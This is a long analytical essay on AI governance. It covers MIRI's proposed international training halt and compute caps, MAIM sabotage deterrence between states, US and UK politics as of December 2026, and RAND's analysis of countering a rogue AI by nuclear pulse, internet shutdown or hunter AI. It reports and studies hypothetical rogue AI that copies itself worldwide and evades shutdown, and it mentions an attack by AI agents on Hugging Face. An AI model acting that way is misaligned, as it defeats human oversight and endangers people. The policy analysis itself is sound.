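*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a companion paper, similarly finds that every plan it considers for a halt depends on substantial control of compute, through chip tracking, data centre monitoring or limits on manufacturing. Most of the plans also rely on tools that are far from ready to use.

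### The draft agreement

Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop large training runs and the research that might make such runs unnecessary, but people could keep using existing models. In the rest of this section, "training halt" refers to this combination.

The United States and China would lead the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore form an Executive Council, which other countries could later join, and press the rest of the world to take part. Council decisions would need the consent of every member. A technical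 body would oversee inspections. In an emergency, it could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The limits depend on the number of operations in a training run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and give inspectors access to their data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
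- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.
- For models that already exist, the limit on further training is 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues set the main cap low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and because better algorithms will make permitted runs more capable. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the cap allows, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. Earlier treaties also set limits below what their members already had. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

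The agreement would also cover the chips themselves. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register the location, type and quantity of their chips, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

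These rules fit together reasonably well. With 16 H100s, a training run takes about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small, unregistered cluster could break the cap, but only very slowly.

Inspectors would check whether registered chips were training new models or only running existing ones. At first they would probably need constant physical access. Chips that could securely report their own use might take another two to five years to develop. Governments would also use satellite images, interviews with researchers, whistleblower protections, and inspections of suspicious sites. International inspectors already monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, but that work doesn't require them to determine what a computer is calculating.

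Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project directly, possibly through sabotage.

Scher and colleagues expect that the training halt might have to last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially. People who expect AI to do much of the alignment research think a short halt could be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early AI systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust. How long a halt should last depends largely on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows.

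### How a fixed cap wears away

A cap on operations limits capability only while algorithms stay the same. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a permitted run after t years can achieve what would take gᵗ times as many operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After three years | After five years | Years until the gain reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
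| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| 3 times | 3 | 27 | 243 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 6 | 216 | 7,776 | 2.6 |

Based on past progress, Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes about 3 times as efficient each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would match a run that uses 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. If training became 6 times as efficient each year, it would match a run that uses 2.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

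Small clusters would become more powerful too. After three years at the lower rate, 16 H100s could do in 27 days what now takes them two years. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the unregistered limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. They would then have to monitor single chips and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible, and they think it would be wrong even if it were.

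These rates are very uncertain. The figure of 3 is an average from years when research effort was also growing quickly (Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it roughly tripled each year). Researchers test ideas by training models, so a cap that prevented many of these tests might slow progress. Some improvements may also work well only in runs larger than the cap.

But progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself made training 7.2 times as efficient. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. AI systems that do research could raise the yearly rate, and an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

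Even if research made training only 1.5 times more efficient each year, a fixed cap on training compute would become much less effective in a little over a decade. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but if efficiency grew 3 times a year, they would have to bring it below 10²² FLOP within five years, a level small laboratories can already reach. A lasting training halt therefore has to slow research as well.

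The draft would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview them and look for signs of secret work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because working on an algorithm takes far less equipment than building a bomb.

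AI systems make enforcement harder because inspectors cannot question thousands of copies of a program the way they would question a scientist. A laboratory could ask permitted models to look for better algorithms while appearing to use them for ordinary programming. *Technical Requirements* lists rules forbidding AI models to do this research as a possible countermeasure, but those rules would be only as reliable as the methods used to train the models.

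The draft also lets people improve how they use existing models, for example with better prompts, because this does not change the models themselves. This exemption is harder to accept now than it was in 2025. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe, but it makes a training halt less reassuring if every existing model stays in use. Scher and colleagues warned that once a trained model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. A halt would therefore have to be stricter the longer governments wait to adopt it.

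### What a training halt would cover

A training halt is mainly meant to prevent takeover by misaligned AI, and that is the risk it would reduce most. While it held, nobody could openly build a system much stronger than today's. Secret projects, unexpected advances in algorithms and existing models would still pose a danger.

A halt would do little about the misuse of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because no treaty can recall every copy. Under the draft, a terrorist could still spend a week adapting one on 16 H100s without permission. The supply of such models keeps growing. In *Call Me A Radical*, Phillips (2026) writes that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled Ergo, a new open-weight model from the company, on 1 December 2026. A training halt would at least stop each new generation of models from giving terrorists more help.

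A halt would have mixed effects on the risk of war. If the United States and China could each verify that the other had stopped, neither would have to rush an unsafe system into use or strike first for fear of losing the race. But both could still put existing AI into weapons, and trying to stop a country that refused to comply could lead to war.

If the halt kept everyone from building a superintelligence, no small group could use one to seize power, but a group could still use existing systems to watch people and replace some soldiers and officials. Humans would also continue to lose influence gradually, though perhaps more slowly, because firms have not yet automated everything that today's models can do. The halt would give governments time to respond to this loss, but they could waste that time.

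While it lasted, the halt would nearly eliminate the danger of a well-meant AI taking charge and then failing. That danger would return if the halt ended with a single internationally monitored AI project that later came to govern.

As before, suppose that each route carries an invented risk of 4%, for a total of 21.7%. A training halt might remove 80% of the risk from takeover, 90% from a failed ruling AI, half from each of war, seizure of power and gradual loss of influence, and a quarter from misuse. The total would fall to 9.8%. The halt would be worth having if its own chance of causing a catastrophe were below about 13.2%.

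That assumes the halt lasts for the whole period. If it has an even chance of collapsing early, with all the danger returning, the total is 15.8% and the highest acceptable danger falls to 7.1%. The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on whether governments could sustain it.

### Cheating in secret and in the open

A government could sign the agreement and continue in secret. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million. If they ran as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for the smaller cluster, they would reach the 10²⁴ cap in 12 days and could do 31 times that much training in a year. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a site of this size.

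Inspectors might learn about a secret AI project from the people involved. Suppose that 50 people know of the project and each has a 2% chance per year of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so within three years is 95%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's yearly chance to 0.2%, the three-year chance drops to 26%. Whistleblowers would therefore be much more likely to expose cheating in open societies than in repressive ones, and governments in open societies would know this when they negotiated.

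Open violation might be harder to stop because it could happen so quickly. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could pass the cap in under three hours and reach 100 times the cap in about 12 days. A training run of that size might not produce a superintelligence, but other countries would have little time to find out. Keeping the chips at a few large sites makes them easier for inspectors to watch, but also easier for a government to seize.

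Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If everyone shut down the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version so that people could keep using current AI. They rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to deter cheating.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues regard even one unauthorised superintelligence as comparable to a full nuclear war, so a training halt would need to be much more reliable.

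### When the halt ends

A cap on training could also create risks when it is lifted. If companies kept making chips while the cap stayed fixed, they might immediately be able to run training a thousand times larger than the cap had allowed. AI could then improve suddenly, and people would have had no experience with the systems in between.

Governments could avoid most of this by raising the cap in stages. If they tripled it every six months and tested the new models before each increase, the cap would rise a thousandfold in about three and a half years. They could also limit chip production during the halt, though this would cost more and affect work unrelated to dangerous AI.

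A halt can end in an orderly way only if the agreement holds until its last day. If it collapsed because one country left, nobody could make the others raise the cap gradually, and they would have strong reasons to use every chip at once. The sudden jump is therefore a serious objection to a halt that is likely to collapse, but a much weaker one if governments can end the halt as planned.

Even a failed halt might have some value if researchers had used the time to make progress on safety. But if safety research needs experiments on the newest models, a cap would limit that research too. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, which would help only if inspectors could tell safety work from work on making AI more capable.

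### Who would hold the power?

The bodies that enforced a training halt could know where almost every large computer was, what it was doing, and what leading scientists were working on. A government could use the same information against political opponents or companies it disliked. Council members could also grant exceptions that benefited themselves. The United States and China could agree to keep advanced AI while denying it to everyone else.

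Scher and colleagues reply that continuing to develop AI as we do now is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people would control it. Under their agreement, several countries would share the supervision, and legal limits could restrict that supervision to AI. This reply is good for anyone who thinks superintelligence is near, but weaker for someone who thinks it is a century away, because the enforcement would create a danger of abuse now to prevent one that might never come.

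A training halt also somewhat resembles Bostrom's singleton, because it would have to stop everyone in the world from doing something they might badly want to do. But the council in the draft would not be a singleton. It would have power only over AI and related chips and research, either of its first two members could block its decisions, and neither could reliably force the other to stay.

It might become more like one over time. As algorithms improved, the council would have to watch smaller clusters, then personal computers, and perhaps a wider range of scientific research. To guarantee that the agreement lasted for centuries, the council would also need the power to stop the United States or China from leaving. A halt of 10 or 20 years could avoid much of this, but a permanent one probably could not.

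### What delay would cost

Any halt on advanced AI delays its benefits, including help against disasters that AI did not cause, such as the engineered diseases that worry Turchin and Denkenberger.

Suppose that advanced AI would cut the yearly chance of some other catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. A 20-year delay would then add about a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a 100-year delay nearly 5%. In the example above, a halt with an even chance of collapsing was worth having only if it caused less than 7.1% of additional danger. A 20-year delay would leave most of that margin, but a 100-year delay would use up more than two-thirds of it.

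A halt could lead to many deaths even without a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented one in ten of those deaths, a 20-year delay would lead to 120 million more deaths, or 1.5% of a world population of eight billion. To save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay, the halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. Many experts put that risk at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues. Someone who agrees with those experts could accept a halt that removed a fifth of the risk, but someone who puts the risk at 1% could not accept even a halt that removed all of it.

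This comparison probably exaggerates the loss. The draft would let people keep using current AI and would allow specialised medical systems, so some of those lives could be saved during the halt. The comparison also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct but mostly just time if AI were delayed.

### The politics in December 2026

A ban on superintelligence now has support across party lines, but no major government has agreed to one. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable. Scher and colleagues report that the statement drew tens of thousands of signatures. According to Miotti, the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security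 adviser.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The House of Commons was due to consider the bill on 13 November. It was unlikely to go much further without government support because bills of this kind rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

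In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills on 23 and 24 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. The pause in the House bill would cover systems that take at least 10²⁵ operations to train, ten times MIRI's cap, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The department would adjust that threshold every year and could account for better algorithms. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the proposal would also direct the government to seek international agreements. Until other countries agreed, however, the proposal would stop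 only American developers.

Critics object that the ban could apply to AI already in use. Even its sponsors say that current systems have some of the traits it would prohibit, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The objection has some force. MeriTalk reports that a summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and some people would say the best models already do. A higher threshold would spare those models but might take effect too late.

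The American bill faced long odds in the Republican Congress, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported in September. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026). Voters also passed about 33 local measures to restrict data centres, though mostly because of concerns about electricity bills and noise. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate on 2 December and plans to reintroduce the bill in January. Trump could still veto the bill, and supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

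Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warned that AI might advance faster than people could understand or control it, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" in September. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September but later that month shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, Rai reported. It also paused training of its most advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable.

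In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve its successors. He also called for a legal limit on how fast AI can build itself, a proposal that drew immediate criticism from the industry, Phillips reports. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on superintelligence, which would require developers to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of capability.

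These delays are short, but they could put a company that acts alone at a disadvantage. The typical lead on the Epoch index has lasted only about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up nearly all of it. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. Nobody outside the companies can make them keep their promises, and a pause by a few American firms would not stop China.

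The Trump administration has refused to impose a slowdown. An executive order rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump also opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

His government has nevertheless started to discuss AI risks with China. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share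 methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. If governments kept that promise, it would reduce the danger of an automated war, which a training halt would leave largely in place. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China also promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Their talks may count as the exchange due by November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the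 dialogue.

The United States and China remain far from a joint halt. The American chip rule of 16 November came three days before the summit, and China threatened countermeasures. Scher and colleagues would use export controls mainly against countries outside an agreement, whereas the United States is using them against China, the partner it would need most. An alert channel and shared testing methods resemble the confidence-building steps that Scher and colleagues would take first, but neither would stop a training run.

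## Destroying computing infrastructure: would it work?

A training halt lasts only as long as governments keep to it. A government that expected a rival to build superintelligence anyway might try to disable the rival's computers. If an AI had already escaped human control, people might try to destroy the computers it ran on. These two aims require very different amounts of destruction.

An attacker only has to destroy most of a project's computers to prevent it from building a dangerous AI. If a training run takes three months and the project loses 90% of its chips, the same run takes 30 months on the remaining chips. Defeating a rogue AI that has copied itself around the world is harder, because people have to destroy every copy that could start again. If there are 100 copies and an attack has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, ten copies survive on average, and the chance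 of destroying all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that powerful states would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that might let its owner dominate the world, and they wanted governments to turn these threats into a stable system they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

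*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument in reply to critics. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear arsenals, and no rival could rely on its promise not to use them. The most plausible way to get that far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Other states would have reason to stop a recursion because the state that started it might gain that lead, or might lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

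The threats would escalate in steps. States would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down before the next.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are now easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A project could protect itself, but that would take time and money it needs for the race.

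The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could still destroy the other after being attacked. MAIM differs in that a state sabotages its rival's AI project before it is finished instead of retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore argue that MAIM can work even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because a project that will probably fail is a poor investment whoever ruins it.

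Acting early also has a disadvantage. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line first among the things that make MAD work. That line is the nuclear attack itself, which nobody is likely to overlook. Under MAIM, a government instead has to act on a forecast of what a rival's computers will soon be able to do.

### Detection and red lines

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing it, others must be able to see the crossing, and everyone must know where the line is. The essay concludes that MAIM has the most difficulty with these three conditions.

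The proposed red line is fully automated AI research, but a developer can approach that in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI abilities also tend to improve together, so a model trained to write better software will probably become better at AI research too. A model's abilities are hard to predict before training and can keep growing afterwards as people connect it to tools. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all of this from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

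Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs a believable threat to get inspections, but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to see, such as a rival's other AI projects or assets that have nothing to do with AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

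Critics also worry that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence. If waiting for a recursion proved too late, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier trigger.

Their other reply is that a red line can be vague. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. But an AI company can't keep away from a vague limit on AI research as easily as a foreign government can avoid attacking the American power grid, because nearly every improvement the company makes to its products brings it closer to the limit.

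The MIRI essay would draw the line much earlier, at manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, because both are easier to monitor. States would then be deterring nearly all advanced AI development, including harmless projects, and the threat of sabotage would enforce something close to the training halt. Yudkowsky proposed this in *TIME* in 2023, writing that countries in an international agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

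### Delay or denial

Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Denial convinces a rival that its project will fail, while punishment makes the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. Attacks limited to AI projects are meant to work by denial, but MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay those projects.

Developers track a model's performance closely during training and keep earlier versions, so they can go back to the last good copy if someone corrupts a run. Damage to the hardware may be limited too. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. A project that lost 11% of its chips would need about 11 extra days to finish a three-month run.

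The MIRI essay also describes tabletop exercises in which players, including its author, act for the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both. Espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes never halted AI development in the games its author had seen, though the essay acknowledges that this is a small sample.

Strikes on data centres could destroy far more than 11% of a project's chips, but the delay would be temporary. Suppose a country loses 90% of its computing power and can't replace any of it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues assume, better algorithms would make up for the loss in about two years. To prolong the delay, the attacker would have to strike again or stop the research on algorithms as well.

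The target could also spread its computing across many sites. An attack would then have to reach machines of different designs under different owners, who might notice it and disconnect before it spread far. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that computing is still very centralised, and that dispersing it or moving it into protected underground data centres would take so much time and money that a rival could catch up. A rival might also plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so. Generals who believed the claim might not trust the model with weapons.

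*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a harder objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would if it refused and its rivals destroyed it. So it might as well refuse, since its rivals may be bluffing or their attack may fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. If rivals tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, a state has a reason to choose safer ones. It also has to spend money on defence instead of research. If it keeps fortifying its project and refuses to negotiate, other states learn that it intends to dominate them and can plan for that. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a rival down, but a state that believed its survival depended on superintelligence could accept these consequences and continue.

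### Escalation

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects were protected well enough to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to keep AI projects somewhat vulnerable. According to Delaney, anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should favour putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgoing the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and disrupt it without missiles. This may make war between states less likely, but a laboratory that is open to Chinese or American spies is also more open to other thieves, which makes misuse more likely. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman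 and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends that governments help to strengthen security around model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI.

States could also attack by mistake. Rehman and his co-authors fear that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to a premature strike. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the race for superintelligence creates this danger, which would exist even without MAIM. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals. They argue that clear steps and regular talks would at least make each side's behaviour easier to predict.

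They are probably right that fear of a rival's superintelligence would exist anyway. But a government that adopted MAIM would also prepare attacks and stake its reputation on carrying them out, which could make a mistaken attack more likely. Nobody has evidence about which effect would be larger. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes that the United States make itself harder to harm, however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it.

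Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence. If China expects that, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works.

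The estimates are one researcher's judgement. The result falls to 15% if each is ten percentage points too high and rises to 39% if each is ten points too low. On Delaney's definitions, the six-month delay alone has a 42% chance, because it does not require the Americans to back down. But six months is far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think alignment might need, so even a successful attack would be useful mainly if it led to a lasting agreement.

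### A rogue AI that has already spread

MAIM works, if at all, by influencing governments, so it would not help against an AI that is already running on computers all over the world without anyone's permission. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do about such an AI.

Vermeer assumes an extreme emergency in which a rogue AI has spread across the world or soon will, can act through machines as well as software, and no longer needs people to maintain it. It threatens human well-being on a huge scale and the survival of the American government. He considers only technical measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States could take alone and quickly. That excludes local steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to negotiate with the AI. This leaves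 three options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue AI.

### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces a burst of energy that can cause damaging voltages in wires and electronics below. Vermeer argues that using it against a rogue AI would make sense only if four assumptions all held:

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics that the AI depends on.
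2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would do more harm to the AI than to people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with a massive nuclear attack.

The effect on computers is highly uncertain because most of them are indoors. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold. Brick and concrete weaken it less, but still significantly, and the buildings that house large computing facilities may offer especially good protection. Many devices also contain parts that guard against static electricity, which would help against the pulse, though how much is hard to predict. Vermeer concludes that the effects are probably unknowable without setting off a real HEMP.

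A very strong pulse also covers a fairly small area. In Vermeer's illustration, the pulse from each detonation is strong enough over 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 detonations, and covering all of it would take about 1,500. Fewer would be needed if a weaker pulse were enough, but a weaker pulse would also be less certain to make the computers fail.

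Delaney mentions a more optimistic estimate, that a small number of detonations over the United States could set AI development back by years. Both estimates can be right because they concern different aims. A country whose power grid has failed can't train large models, even if most of its chips still work, but a rogue AI needs only a few working computers with their own power supply.

Damage to the grid might still hurt the AI, and Vermeer thinks a pulse could be effective against power lines. But people need electricity and communications too, partly to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover faster than people would. A stronger attack does not solve this problem, because it destroys more of humanity's computers along with more of the AI's.

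Using HEMP also risks retaliation. Unless the United States had convinced other governments of its purpose, it would look to them exactly like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer expects that this could provoke even partner countries. Warning everyone first might reduce the danger, but it would take time and trust, and HEMP is attractive mainly because one country could use it quickly and without others' trust.

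If the four assumptions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all four hold would be about 6%. Vermeer gives no probability, but he says it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold, especially if the effect has to be global. If people knew where the AI was running, they could probably stop it with something much less destructive, such as a local power cut.

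### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and its copies from working together. But nobody runs the internet as a whole. It consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks, and its designers intended it to route data around failures.

One of the three general approaches Vermeer considers is for the companies that carry most international traffic to all stop directing it. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the United States would need control over most of those companies at the same time, and many of them are foreign.

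Governments could instead disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer thinks this might be more practical, since most of the organisations that run its central servers are American. But many other computers keep copies of the same information, so names would stop working only gradually. An AI could also use the numbers directly, since a capable one is unlikely to find them hard to remember, as people do.

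The remaining approach is to disconnect the equipment physically. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and more than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. There are also satellites, connections within countries and private links between large companies. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to act together. Disabling the busiest connections could disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available.

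A partial shutdown would mostly slow the AI down. Copying a one-terabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If a shutdown removed 99% of the capacity, the same transfer would take about nine days, though short messages between existing copies would hardly slow down. The delay in copying could be valuable if people had another way to eliminate the AI in the meantime.

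Any shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached, and organise that work without the internet.

### Using AI against AI

Specialised AI might do that work. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving the rogue AI less to run on. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

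Either kind could attack the rogue AI without destroying the power grid. But it would have to keep adapting as the rogue AI adapted, and the independence this requires might make it hard to control. Strict limits might leave it too weak to win. Designers could build in an off switch for use afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

Defenders might have an important advantage in computing power. A rogue AI would have to steal its computing power from many scattered machines, while an AI hunting it could have whole data centres to itself. This assumes that the rogue AI had not already taken over the data centres, and that the extra computing power would make up for the tighter control on the hunting AI.

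Vermeer suggests combining the three options. Specialised AI could attack first, an internet shutdown could then limit whatever survived, and HEMP would remain a last resort. The order matters because the specialised AI needs working networks to reach its target. After a shutdown, people could not easily send it after copies they had missed.

He draws three conclusions, which he describes as initial:

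- Existing technical tools are unlikely to defeat a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Specialised AI looks relatively more promising, but it is highly speculative.
- Governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, so that many countries can respond locally and together.
- Since there may be no effective cure, preventing such a crisis is extremely important.

The paper is a preliminary study of three options and leaves out slower measures that many countries could take together. But these conclusions are hard to dispute if the AI has already made many independent copies of itself. In the earlier example of 100 copies, even a method that destroyed 99% of them would probably leave one.

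### Finding out who is behind an attack

People may not know that they are facing a rogue AI. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, participants played senior officials who advise the US president on national security, responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, AI has taken control of robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. For example, a president might threaten retaliation if China is responsible, but if a rogue AI is responsible, the president may urgently need China's help to shut down infected computers, and a threat could make that help impossible to get.

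A drastic response therefore requires very good evidence. Suppose that one in ten attacks of this kind really comes from a rogue AI, and that investigators are right 90% of the time about whether an attack does. Out of 100 attacks, they would correctly attribute nine to a rogue AI and wrongly attribute another nine to one, so their reports of a rogue AI would be right only half the time. With 99% accuracy, those reports would be right 92% of the time, which still leaves about a one in 12 chance that a nuclear pulse would be a response to the wrong enemy.

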